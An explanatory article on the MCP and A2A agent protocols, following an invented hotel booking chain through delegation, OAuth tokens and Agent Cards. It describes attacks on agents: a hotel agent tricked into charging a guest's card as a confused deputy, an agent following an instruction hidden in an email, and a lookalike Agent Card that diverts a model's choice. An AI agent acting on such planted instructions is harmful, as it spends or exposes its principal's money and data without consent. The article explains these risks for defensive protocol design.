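# Agent-to-agent communication protocols and their safety gaps

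## What do agent protocols do, and who takes part?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or booking a room. Nearly all of these actions require other software, and sometimes an agent from another company. Agent communication protocols are the shared rules for these exchanges. They set out how an agent learns what a tool or another agent offers, how it formats a request and how it receives the result.

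Two protocols dominate. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, between an agent and its tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer, between peer agents. Many systems need both, since an agent that takes on a job over A2A usually has to call tools to finish it.

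### Why shared protocols arose

The main argument for a standard is that it reduces the number of integrations developers have to build. If N applications each need to reach M tools without a common format, developers must write N × M connectors, each with its own login, data format and upkeep. With a common format, they implement the protocol once for each application and each tool, or N + M times in all. MCP Explained, an educational guide, gives the example of ten applications and ten tools, which would need up to a hundred separate connectors without a standard but twenty implementations with one. The gap grows with every addition, since an eleventh tool would need ten new connectors without a standard and only one new implementation with it.

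Agents that hand work to each other face a similar problem, because any agent may send or receive work. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so twenty agents make 190. Engineers in supply chains and financial services kept running into this problem, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both protocols. Agents built on different frameworks could not pass work to each other without code written for that pair, and engineers had to start again with every new supplier.

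Hand-built connectors had a useful side effect, because somebody had to decide to build each one, and the two companies would normally have exchanged keys, and probably signed a contract, beforehand. A standard removes the work of building a connector and can also remove the occasion for that decision, since an agent can now contact a company that its owner has never heard of.

### A trip for €600

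Ana wants a hotel in Lisbon for two nights and tells her assistant, an AI agent, that it may spend up to €600. The assistant cannot book hotels, so it delegates the job over A2A to a travel company's agent. That agent picks a hotel and delegates the booking, again over A2A, to the hotel's agent. The hotel's agent then charges €540 to Ana's card by calling a tool on a payment company's MCP server. Delegation here means passing on a task and some authority to carry it out, and each step from one agent to the next is called a hop.

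The chain is invented but plausible. Google's published uses for A2A include travel planning, according to The Information's *Panel Recap*. *Protocols in Production* (AI Central, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an account over MCP and passes the case to a billing agent over A2A. The billing agent then uses MCP to reach a payments system.

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. In Ana's chain the principals differ from link to link:

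| Party | Part it plays | Whom it acts for |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant | A2A client agent: it asks for the work | Ana |
| Travel company's agent | Remote agent towards the assistant, client agent towards the hotel's agent | The travel company |
| Hotel's agent | Remote agent towards the travel company's agent; user of the payment tool | The hotel |
| Payment server | MCP server: it offers the charging tool | The payment company that runs it |

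Only the assistant has Ana as its principal. The travel company's agent works on her request, but it works for the travel company, which may earn more commission from one hotel than from another. The hotel wants to fill its more expensive rooms. The payment server in this example is a program rather than an agent, and it executes the calls it receives on whatever terms the payment company has agreed with the hotel. This arrangement isn't sinister, since a human travel agent is in much the same position with a customer, but Ana's limit has to pass through two agents that do not work for her before any money moves.

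### Charging the card: one MCP call

The last and simplest link uses MCP, which divides the work among three roles. The host is the AI application, in this case the hotel's booking system with the agent's model inside it. The host creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server provides features for the agent to use, including tools (functions the model can have the server run) and resources (data to read, such as a table of exchange rates).

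The host is responsible for most of the safety. According to the architecture page of the official Model Context Protocol site, the host controls which connections a client may make, enforces security policy and consent, and handles the user's authorization decisions. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The payment server should therefore get an amount and a card reference, but not what the guest wrote about her bad back.

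The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. For example, a `charge_card` tool might take an amount, a currency and a card reference. The host gives these descriptions to the model. If the model selects `charge_card`, it fills in the arguments, and the client sends the tool's name and those values in a `tools/call` request. The server charges the card and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The official Model Context Protocol page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts.

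Whoever writes the tool chooses its arguments. If the payment company's developers did not include a field for "the most this customer agreed to pay", the call contains €540 but not the €600 limit.

Until the summer of 2026, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version, and could then keep a session open. The version dated 2026-07-28 removed both. Each request is now independent and carries the protocol version, the client's identity and a list of what the client can handle, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's abilities in advance, but doesn't have to. The change was made to help servers scale, so that a company running fifty copies of its server can let any copy answer any request, with no shared memory between them.

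Some jobs, such as a half-finished booking, do need memory. For these, the server issues an identifier, which the release post calls a handle, and the model passes it back with the next call. If a server needs something from the user during a call, it returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The release post quotes Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, who expects to use this to let people confirm a query before it deletes data. A payment company could also ask for confirmation before a charge, but the request would go to someone at the hotel, if anyone, and not to Ana.

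### Handing over the trip: one A2A task

Ana's assistant has a harder job than the hotel's agent because it has to find an unfamiliar agent, decide whether to use it, and then wait, perhaps for hours, for a result.

An A2A exchange starts with the Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's name, address, skills and accepted login methods. Companies usually host the card at a fixed path on their own web domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, but a client can also get it from a directory or be configured by hand with the card's address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen fields in the version 1.0 card, eight of them compulsory. These include a free-text description of the agent and a list of its skills, each with its own description and, often, sample requests. The assistant's model uses these self-descriptions to decide whether to send the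 agent work. Both the login methods field and authentication itself are optional.

If the card does name login methods, the assistant uses one of them. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, lists the choices: an API key, ordinary web authentication, the standards OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, or mutual TLS, in which both machines present certificates. All of these are existing web technologies, and A2A adds no login system of its own.

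Then the assistant calls `SendMessage`. A message consists of parts, which may be text, files or structured data. Ana's request could be a single line of text asking for two nights in Lisbon for at most €600. The travel company's agent may answer directly. For longer work, it creates a task, the protocol's unit of work, with an identifier that both sides use from then on.

A task moves through defined states, starting with submitted and then working. It can pause as input-required, for example if the remote agent needs to know which dates Ana wanted, or as auth-required if the agent needs further credentials. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. The assistant can wait for the call to return, check the state periodically with `GetTask`, keep a stream of updates open, or register a web address where the remote agent will send updates. The remote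 agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation, as what A2A calls an artifact.

While Ana's task is marked "working", the travel company's agent opens a second task with the hotel's agent, this time acting as the client. The assistant may never learn of it. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

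That choice makes sense because agents from different makers run on different frameworks, and a protocol that required them to expose their internals in a common form would have to standardise those internals too. Companies also don't want to show their reasoning or data to a competitor's software. Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud, quoted in The Information, says MCP works well for a single developer or department that already has full access to the data and tools, while A2A is for working across silos.

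An MCP server's internals are hidden too. The hotel's agent cannot inspect the payment company's code, but a call to `charge_card` requests one specific action, and the card statement will show whether it happened. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon" leaves much to the remote agent's judgement, and the state "completed" is only that agent's own report. A2A does not require the travel company's agent to reveal enough for Ana's assistant to tell how many hotels it compared, or whether it passed on the €600 limit at all.

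### Who is asking, and what may they do?

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. When the hotel's agent asks for a charge, the payment server first checks that the request really comes from the hotel. It then looks up whether the hotel may charge cards, and refuses the request if it may not.

OAuth is the usual standard for authorization on the web, and both protocols draw on it. It lets a person give a program limited use of an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. Suppose Ana's assistant needs to check her calendar for free nights. It sends her to the calendar provider's login page, where she signs in and approves the access. The provider then issues an access token, a credential that the assistant presents with each request to show what it may do. MCP's new design has no session to keep track of the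 user's identity, so every request must include the token. Arcade, a company that sells software for connecting agents to tools, considers this a benefit because the agent can act as the actual user on each call.

Two limits on a token, its scope and its audience, come up often in arguments about agents. The scope is the set of actions the token permits, such as reading the calendar without changing it. The audience is the one service for which the provider issued the token. A mail service that receives Ana's calendar token should refuse it, even though the token is genuine. Without that rule, any service that received one of Ana's tokens could use it at another service in her name.

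Even when checks of identity, scope and audience are correct, someone can trick a program into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who is not entitled to it. Norm Hardy called such a program a confused deputy in 1988. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to write debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the billing file because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

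The hotel's agent could easily become one, because it holds a valid token that lets it charge guests' cards. Suppose a stranger's agent asks it for a suite and tells it to bill the card on Ana's booking. If the hotel's agent complies, the payment server verifies the caller, the audience and that the action is permitted, then charges the card, but nobody has checked whether Ana agreed.

How firmly a protocol guards against such things depends on whether its specification uses MUST, SHOULD or MAY. As defined in RFC 2119, an internet standards document from 1997, MUST marks a rule that every implementation has to follow, SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks something optional. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools, every request MUST include certain metadata, such as the protocol version, and there SHOULD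 always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. A client that omits the version therefore breaks the specification, while a hotel that lets its agent charge cards all night unsupervised can still comply if it has weighed the consequences and has good reason.

### From two companies to one foundation

MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Anthropic's desktop program for its model Claude, talking to a server process on the same machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the 2026 version. In that setting, the server has little need to check who is calling. Other companies soon adopted the protocol, including Anthropic's direct competitor OpenAI, which supported it in its toolkit for building agents from March 2025 and in ChatGPT's developer mode from September, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to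 the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, as one of its founding projects.

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, by which time Google counted over 100 companies in support. IBM's competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025, before the field had time to split between the two standards.

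Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026. It let an agent offer several technical ways to reach it, let client and agent agree on a version, and added optional cryptographic signing of Agent Cards. It also made many breaking changes. Ghumare, who wrote an early guide to the protocol, now considers almost every guide from 2025 wrong in its details, including his own. Rijo records that by November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

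On 17 August 2026, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation backs both A2A's old home and its new one, so the move changed less than the headlines implied, but it put MCP and A2A under one governing structure. The Agentic AI Foundation had 49 members at its launch and more than 250 by August, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026). The two protocols are still separate systems, and *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent bridging them has to reconcile two trust models, and that attackers can exploit the mismatch. The hotel's agent is such a bridge, since it takes orders over A2A and spends money over MCP.

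### How much each protocol is used

Several download counts point to heavy use of MCP. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its software kits, the packages developers use to add the protocol to a program. An outside audit by veda.ng found a similar total in the public package registries, with about 328 million downloads for Python and 198 million for JavaScript and TypeScript in the 30 days to 9 August. According to AI Central, the figure for those languages was 97 million in February, so it grew more than fivefold in half a year.

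Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly and many developers receive the MCP kit only because another package includes it. The number of servers is better evidence that people are building with MCP. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of about 177,000 MCP tools, identified 16,956 servers through searches of GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and 2,437 in a registry called Smithery. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that alter something in the outside world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65%, according to figures from the same research cited in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. A server like the one at Ana's payment company is now closer to typical than it would have been at the start of that period.

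Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, up from 50 a year earlier. They include Amazon's cloud division, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. The large cloud platforms have built the protocol in. But "supporting" can mean anything from running the protocol in production to allowing a logo to be used, and outside measurements are much more modest.

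A2A's Python kit was downloaded about 14 million times in the month of the veda.ng audit, roughly once for every 23 downloads of MCP's. That ratio probably overstates the difference in deliberate use, because so many agent toolkits bundle MCP, but bundling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* reports that Emerton Data, an AI consultancy that automates one business process at a time for its clients, relies heavily on MCP and has so far had little use for A2A. Mohamed Khalfallah, a partner at the firm, attributes this to customers still building agents that do a single job and have no other agents to delegate to.

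Few websites publish an Agent Card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The veda.ng audit looked at 28 of the largest consumer and business sites and found none. At least twelve of those sites did publish llms.txt, a plain text file that helps language models read a site, so some large companies are willing to publish machine-readable files. But an Agent Card points to a live agent that strangers can call, and a company that has spent years keeping bots out may not want that.

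Neither search could reach company networks or closed arrangements between firms that already know each other, where a good part of A2A's use probably takes place. The phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its built-in assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS system, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the Chinese messaging app WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants in the same way. Such traffic could be very large even if none of the agents had a public card. The searches are directly relevant to Ana's case, in which an assistant finds a travel company's agent on the open web and sends it work with no prior agreement between their owners. A2A's designers provided for this from the beginning, but as of late 2026 it hardly happens.

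## How does an MCP server decide which requests to accept?

Strangers rarely connect over A2A so far, but they do so all the time in MCP. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) describes a common situation in which a user wants to connect an application to a server, but neither the application's developer nor the server's operator has heard of the other's software. The server still has to decide which requests to accept. MCP uses a login procedure built on OAuth, which gives the client an access token that the server checks on every request.

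Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes authorization optional. Servers reached over the web SHOULD follow the standard procedure if they support authorization, and the many MUSTs that follow apply only to developers who adopt that procedure. A payment server that charged cards for anyone who asked would be reckless, but it would not violate the specification.

Local servers SHOULD NOT adopt MCP's authorization specification. A host can start an MCP server as a program on the user's own computer and exchange messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). Such a server takes its credentials from the environment, such as an API key the user has saved in a setting. It may also have direct access to the user's files, so the important decision comes when the user installs it. Checking tokens would not stop a malicious startup command in a configuration file or malicious code in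 the server itself, which are among the main dangers listed in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*.

### From a refused request to a token

The manager of Ana's hotel is connecting its booking system to the payment company's MCP server for the first time. The connection involves three programs: the client inside the booking system, the MCP server, and an authorization server, which signs people in and issues tokens. The payment company may run the authorization server itself or use another firm's.

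The client first sends a request with no token. The payment server refuses it with status code 401, the web's standard reply to a caller who hasn't logged in, and can include the address of a file about itself. If the address is missing, the client looks for the file at fixed paths on the server's domain. The file lists at least one authorization server. The client picks one and downloads a second file, which gives that authorization server's official name (its issuer) and the addresses where people log in and programs get tokens.

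By now the client has followed several links from a server it doesn't know, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires it to check that the issuer in the second file matches the address where it found the file. A file on an attacker's domain that names an honest company as its issuer fails this check. A malicious server can also direct a client that runs in a data centre to an internal address where the cloud provider supplies credentials to its own machines, and then read the response in the client's error messages. Developers of such clients MUST consider this risk, but blocking private addresses is only recommended (SHOULD).

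Next, the client needs an identifier so that the authorization server can tell which application is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference. If the maker of the booking system has already registered it with the payment company, the client uses that registration. Otherwise, the client provides the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, a file that describes it. If that isn't possible, it registers during the connection process or prompts the user to enter the details.

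The client then opens the authorization server's login page in the manager's browser. It sends its identifier, the scopes it wants, the address of the server where it will use the token, and a hash (a scrambled version) of a random secret it has just generated. The manager signs in, sees which application is requesting access, and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must include the original secret in this exchange, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. This safeguard is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

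From then on, the client attaches the token to every request. The payment server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server. If the token is invalid or expired, the server returns another 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server returns a 403 listing the missing scopes, and the client can ask the manager to approve them.

The rules vary in strength from step to step:

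| Step | MUST | SHOULD or MAY |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | Server answers a missing or invalid token with a 401 | Server SHOULD list the scopes the request needs |
| Discovery | Server publishes the location of its authorization server; client checks the issuer | Client SHOULD block private network addresses |
| Client identification | Client obtains an identifier | Both sides SHOULD support metadata documents and MAY support on-the-spot registration |
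| Consent | Client uses PKCE, and gives up if the authorization server lacks it; client names the target server | Client SHOULD request only the scopes it needs; authorization server SHOULD put its issuer name in the response |
| Token | Client names the target server again | Authorization server SHOULD issue short-lived tokens |
| Server's check | Client sends the token with every request; server accepts only tokens for itself | Server SHOULD answer too narrow a scope with a 403 and the missing scopes |

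According to the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, a general-purpose client usually can't judge which scopes it needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but nothing in the procedure enforces this. When the client later needs more scopes, it requests them together with all the old ones to avoid losing any. A long-lived connection therefore tends to accumulate permissions, and the procedure has no step for the client to give any up.

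### What each revision repaired

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. The MCP project added one in March 2025, based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. The framework made MCP servers responsible for logging users in and issuing tokens, so a developer who wanted to share a tool also had to run a login system.

The June 2025 revision moved the handling of users and tokens from the MCP server to a dedicated authorization server, according to Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the login company Okta. A company can now put an MCP server behind the login system it already has.

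Clients also had to start naming the server for which they wanted a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For example, the hotel might connect to a crooked firm's server for booking airport transfers. That server lists the payment company's authorization server as its own, so the manager sees a familiar login page and signs in. The client then sends the resulting token to the transfer firm, which uses it to charge cards. Under the June rule, the client's request names the transfer firm's server, so the payment company's authorization server can refuse the request or issue a token whose audience is the transfer firm. The payment server will reject that token.

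The client MUST name the target and the MCP server MUST check the audience, but the authorization server between them is a weak point. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* limits the benefit of these rules to cases "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". An older authorization server may ignore the named target and issue tokens with no particular audience. The MCP server then has to reject them, which breaks the connection, or find another way to verify that it is the intended recipient. An operator with customers waiting may be tempted to accept the tokens without verifying this.

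In November 2025 the MCP project changed how clients unknown to a server identify themselves. The usual method had been Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client sends a description of itself and immediately receives an identifier. Carleton and Parecki objected that authorization servers had to maintain databases that could grow without limit, decide when entries expired, and trust whatever each client claimed about itself. Any program could register under the name of a well-known assistant.

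With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's identifier is the address of a file on its maker's website. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that it contains the same address and lists the place where the browser will deliver the authorization code. An attacker who copies a well-known application's name still can't put a file on its domain, and an operator can accept only domains it trusts. Under the plan in GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, GitLab no longer needs a registration database because every copy of the Claude desktop application points to one shared file. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the documents as a recommended mechanism. Dynamic registration went from a SHOULD to a MAY, and the July 2026 revision deprecated it.

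Desktop applications are still a problem because the browser delivers their authorization code to a port on the user's computer. Malicious software on that computer can present the real application's address, listen on the same port and collect the code once the user approves. Carleton and Parecki concede that the server would see the correct file and the user would see the correct name. They left a full solution out of their proposal and pointed out that dynamic registration has the same flaw. Authorization servers SHOULD show an extra warning for such applications, but users who see it for every legitimate desktop program will probably learn to ignore it. The underlying standard is also unfinished. Parecki and Smith (2026) published draft 02 of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* in July 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, but MCP's rules still refer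 to draft 00.

The July 2026 revision addressed mix-up attacks, which Model Context Protocol (2026) considers more prevalent in MCP because a single client deals with many servers. This time the crooked transfer firm runs its own authorization server:

1. The manager starts to log in to the transfer service, and the firm's authorization server redirects the browser to the payment company's login page.
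2. The manager, who uses both services, signs in and approves. The browser brings the client a genuine code from the payment company.
3. The client's records show a login with the transfer firm, so it sends the code there, along with the PKCE secret.
4. The firm exchanges the code and the secret for a token that works at the payment server.

PKCE fails here because the client sends the secret to the attacker. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, naming the target server doesn't help either, because the attacker's authorization server intercepts the request before the legitimate one receives it.

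*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposes that authorization servers add their issuer name to the response that carries the authorization code. The client compares this name with the one it recorded before opening the browser. In the example, the client expects the transfer firm's name, finds the payment company's and discards the code. OAuth also allows clients to defend against this by using a separate return address for each authorization server, but a static metadata document cannot list all those addresses in advance.

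Clients MUST make the comparison, but sending the name is only a SHOULD for authorization servers, because some don't send it yet. If the payment company's server omits its name, the client rejects the response only if the authorization server in its records has advertised that it always sends one. In this attack, the server in the client's records belongs to the transfer firm, which can choose not to advertise this. The protection therefore depends on the payment company's server sending its name. The project expects to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a future version.

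According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the same revision also added a rule that a client MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. Without this rule, an MCP server could collect a client's credentials by changing the authorization server it lists.

### Why a server may not pass a token on

To process a charge, the payment server may need another service, such as a bank's fraud check. The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, which here would mean forwarding the hotel's token to the bank, even though that would be easiest. Under the protocol's rules, a server MUST NOT accept tokens for other services or send them onward.

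Forwarding works only if the bank accepts tokens whose audience is another service. If services accept such tokens, a thief who steals one from the least secure service can use it at all the others. A client could also send its token directly to the bank, bypassing any spending limits or monitoring on the payment server. The bank might also wrongly assume that the payment server had checked the token before forwarding it.

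Passthrough also makes logs less reliable. The bank's logs may show the hotel as the source of a request that the payment server sent, so investigators would struggle to work out which company did what after a fraud. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the ban is useful even for servers that only relay requests to an existing service, where it can seem like needless work to developers. Such servers may need security controls later, and these are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

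Instead, the payment server should obtain its own token from the bank's authorization server. That token identifies the payment company to the bank. But the original caller's token stops at the payment server, so the payment company's records may be the only link between the hotel's request and the fraud check. Each further agent or service in a chain adds another break between the original request and the final action.

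### The proxy server as a confused deputy

Some MCP servers mainly connect agents to another company's service, and users log in to that service through them. The specification calls these proxy servers. Ana's assistant might reach her calendar through a proxy that a small software company runs. The calendar provider identifies the proxy by a single fixed client ID, whichever assistant is using it.

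When Ana connects her assistant, the calendar provider asks whether the proxy may have access. She approves, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser to remember her answer. Later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy, with a return address on the attacker's own site, and sends Ana a link that starts a login. When she clicks it, the provider finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code to the proxy. The proxy creates its own code and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can use Ana's calendar through the proxy, although she never agreed to this.

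The proxy is a confused deputy, since it uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone Ana did not approve. The attack requires all four of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company's authorization server.
- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
- The other company's authorization server remembers the user's consent with a cookie.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before it sends the browser on.

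The proxy's operator can't control the calendar provider's cookies, and often can't avoid the fixed ID, because the provider may have no way to register each client separately. MCP therefore removes the fourth condition. The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the provider. Its consent page MUST name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the code. If the proxy sets the cookie that tracks the login before the user approves, an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the consent page.

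Retiring dynamic registration won't fix this by itself. An attacker can publish a metadata document on a domain it owns. If the proxy accepts any domain and doesn't ask Ana, it will still deliver the code there. If the proxy does ask, Ana still has to notice that the name or address on the page is not her assistant's.

### What changed when sessions ended

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argued for removing sessions from MCP because server developers could not predict how long a session would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one session until they closed, and web applications typically started one with each page load. A shopping basket stored in a session could disappear before the next call or appear in an unrelated conversation.

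The model can see the handles that replaced sessions, so it can keep two baskets apart or give one to another agent. But handles also end up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to other agents, where other people can find them.

The payment server issues a handle for each unfinished charge. If a second hotel got hold of a handle that belongs to Ana's hotel, it could log in with its own valid token, send the stolen handle and change where the money goes. The official guidance calls this attack state handle hijacking. It works when a server doesn't check whether the handle belongs to the caller.

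The guidance says that servers with authorization MUST verify every request and MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. They SHOULD make handles hard to guess and SHOULD bind each one to a user, for example by storing the basket under both the handle and the user's identity from the token. The second hotel can exploit the gap between these requirements and recommendations because it has authenticated properly with its own token. If a server checks that token and then opens whichever charge the handle names, it is using the handle as authorization rather than authentication, which is just as dangerous here. Servers also MUST take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorized parties, which arguably covers this case, but the specific check that would stop the second hotel is only recommended.

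Alexander's own principle, "Possession is not authorization", is stricter. A server with logins should check on each request that the caller may use the handle, much as Google checks who may open a document even if many people know its address. Alexander presents this as design advice, not a rule. Requiring it of every server would be difficult because servers without logins have no user to bind a handle to. On those servers, anyone with the handle has access, so Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Binding each handle to one user would also prevent people from sharing a basket with a colleague, and Alexander lists such sharing as an advantage of handles.

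The project was more cautious about long-running tasks. It removed the request for listing a server's tasks because, without sessions, the server couldn't safely limit the list to the right caller. For handles, whoever writes each tool is responsible for limiting access, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk from one layer to another.

### When the employer decides

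Under the standard procedure, a person approves every connection. A hotel chain with 2,000 employees and thirty MCP servers could need 60,000 approvals, and its security staff might see none of them. According to the IETF draft that MCP's solution is based on, an ordinary OAuth login connects two applications directly, so the connection isn't visible to the identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to their work accounts.

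Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, lets an employer's identity provider decide which MCP servers an employee can use through an AI application. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how the employee signs in to the application through the identity provider, and the application keeps the proof of identity. When the application needs an MCP server, it sends the proof to the identity provider, which checks the employer's policy on factors such as the person's role or department. If the policy allows access, the identity provider issues a short-lived signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the ID-JAG certifies that this user may reach this MCP server through this application. The application then exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary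 access token at the MCP server's authorization server.

The employer can set policy in one place and keep a single record of who received access. It can also prevent staff from accidentally connecting a personal account to a work tool. When someone leaves, an administrator can withdraw access centrally. The documentation describes this as immediate, but a token already issued by the MCP server's authorization server may keep working until it expires, unless that server also receives notice of the change.

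Employees no longer see a consent screen for each server. The Model Context Protocol project's announcement presents this as a benefit, since organisations had complained about repeated prompts. But the only human approval of a connection may now be a policy that an administrator set months earlier. This seems reasonable for routine office tools, because an employee who clicks through thirty screens on the first day isn't giving each one much thought.

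The extension is now stable, with Okta as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic has added it to Claude, and Microsoft has added it to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. Servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma and others accept it. It can help the hotel chain but not Ana, a private customer with no employer to manage her assistant's connections.

### What a valid token does not show

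When the hotel's agent asks to charge €540 to Ana's card, the payment server can confirm that the token is genuine, current, issued for that server, and scoped to allow card charges. It can't tell which agent sent the request, because the client ID identifies an application, and all copies of that application may share it. If the booking system runs ten agents through one connection, the payment server can't distinguish them. Clients SHOULD also state their name in each request, but the token check doesn't verify that name. A thief with a stolen token can also send requests that pass the same checks.

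The token doesn't show the purpose of a request either. A scope for creating charges allows a charge of €5,400 as well as one of €540, and a charge for a stranger's suite as well as one for Ana's two nights. The payment company could define narrower scopes, such as a separate one for large charges, but the token still wouldn't show the reason for any particular charge.

The payment server also cannot check whether anyone wanted this call. The user consents at login, before the agent receives the messages that lead it to act. If the agent follows an instruction hidden in a guest's email, it sends the same token as it would for a genuine booking. Some clients act on their own behalf, with no user to approve anything. At the hotel, the manager gave approval on the day the hotel connected its booking system, and Ana had no part in it.

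## How does an agent check who another agent is?

The payment company at least has a contract with the hotel. Ana's assistant may know nothing about the travel company's agent beyond its Agent Card, and the travel company's agent may know just as little about the hotel's. Before it sends work to a stranger, an agent needs answers to four questions:

- Who published this description?
- Who controls the address in it?
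- Can the agent do what the description lists?
- Will the agent act honestly?

These four things need different kinds of evidence, though people can easily lump them together as "trusted". A cryptographic signature can show who published a card, and a web certificate can show who controls a domain. Neither shows that an agent is good at booking hotels. An agent that books hotels very well, under its owner's real name, can still steer Ana towards whichever hotel pays the most commission.

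### What an Agent Card contains

The hotel in Ana's chain, which we can call Hotel Mirante, might fill in the fourteen fields defined in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* like this:

| Field | In Hotel Mirante's card | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | "Hotel Mirante Booking Agent" | Yes |
| `description` | A sentence or two on what the agent does | Yes |
| `version` | The agent's own version, such as 1.0.0 | Yes |
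| `supportedInterfaces` | The addresses where the agent takes requests, in order of preference, each with its message format and A2A version | Yes |
| `capabilities` | Whether the agent can stream updates or send notifications, and which extensions to A2A it uses | Yes |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The types of data it accepts and returns, such as plain text | Yes |
| `skills` | "Book a room", with an identifier, a description, keywords and perhaps sample requests | Yes |
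| `provider` | The hotel's name and website | No |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | The login methods the agent accepts, and which of them a caller needs | No |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links to a manual and a logo | No |
| `signatures` | One or more signatures over the card | No |

Whoever writes the card fills in every field, so a fraudster can name a famous hotel chain as the provider. The skills are also unverified, and A2A has no shared vocabulary for them. One hotel may use the keyword "booking" and another "reservations". As Ghumare points out, the client therefore has to rely on a model's judgement or a routing table written by its developer to match a task to an agent.

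### A copy with one changed line

Suppose a fraudster copies Hotel Mirante's card and edits only the address:

| Field | Genuine card | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Hotel Mirante Booking Agent | Hotel Mirante Booking Agent |
| `provider` | Hotel Mirante | Hotel Mirante |
| `skills` | Book a room; change a booking | Book a room; change a booking |
| Address in `supportedInterfaces` | `agent.hotelmirante.example/a2a` | `agent.hotel-mirante.example/a2a` |

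A model that selects agents by name and skills has no basis for choosing between the two cards, and if it picks the copy, Ana's details go to the fraudster. Fu, Chen and colleagues call this agent card shadowing in *Safeguarding AI Agents*. The fake card in their example also has slightly different skill descriptions, and they warn of agent names that differ from the real one by a typo.

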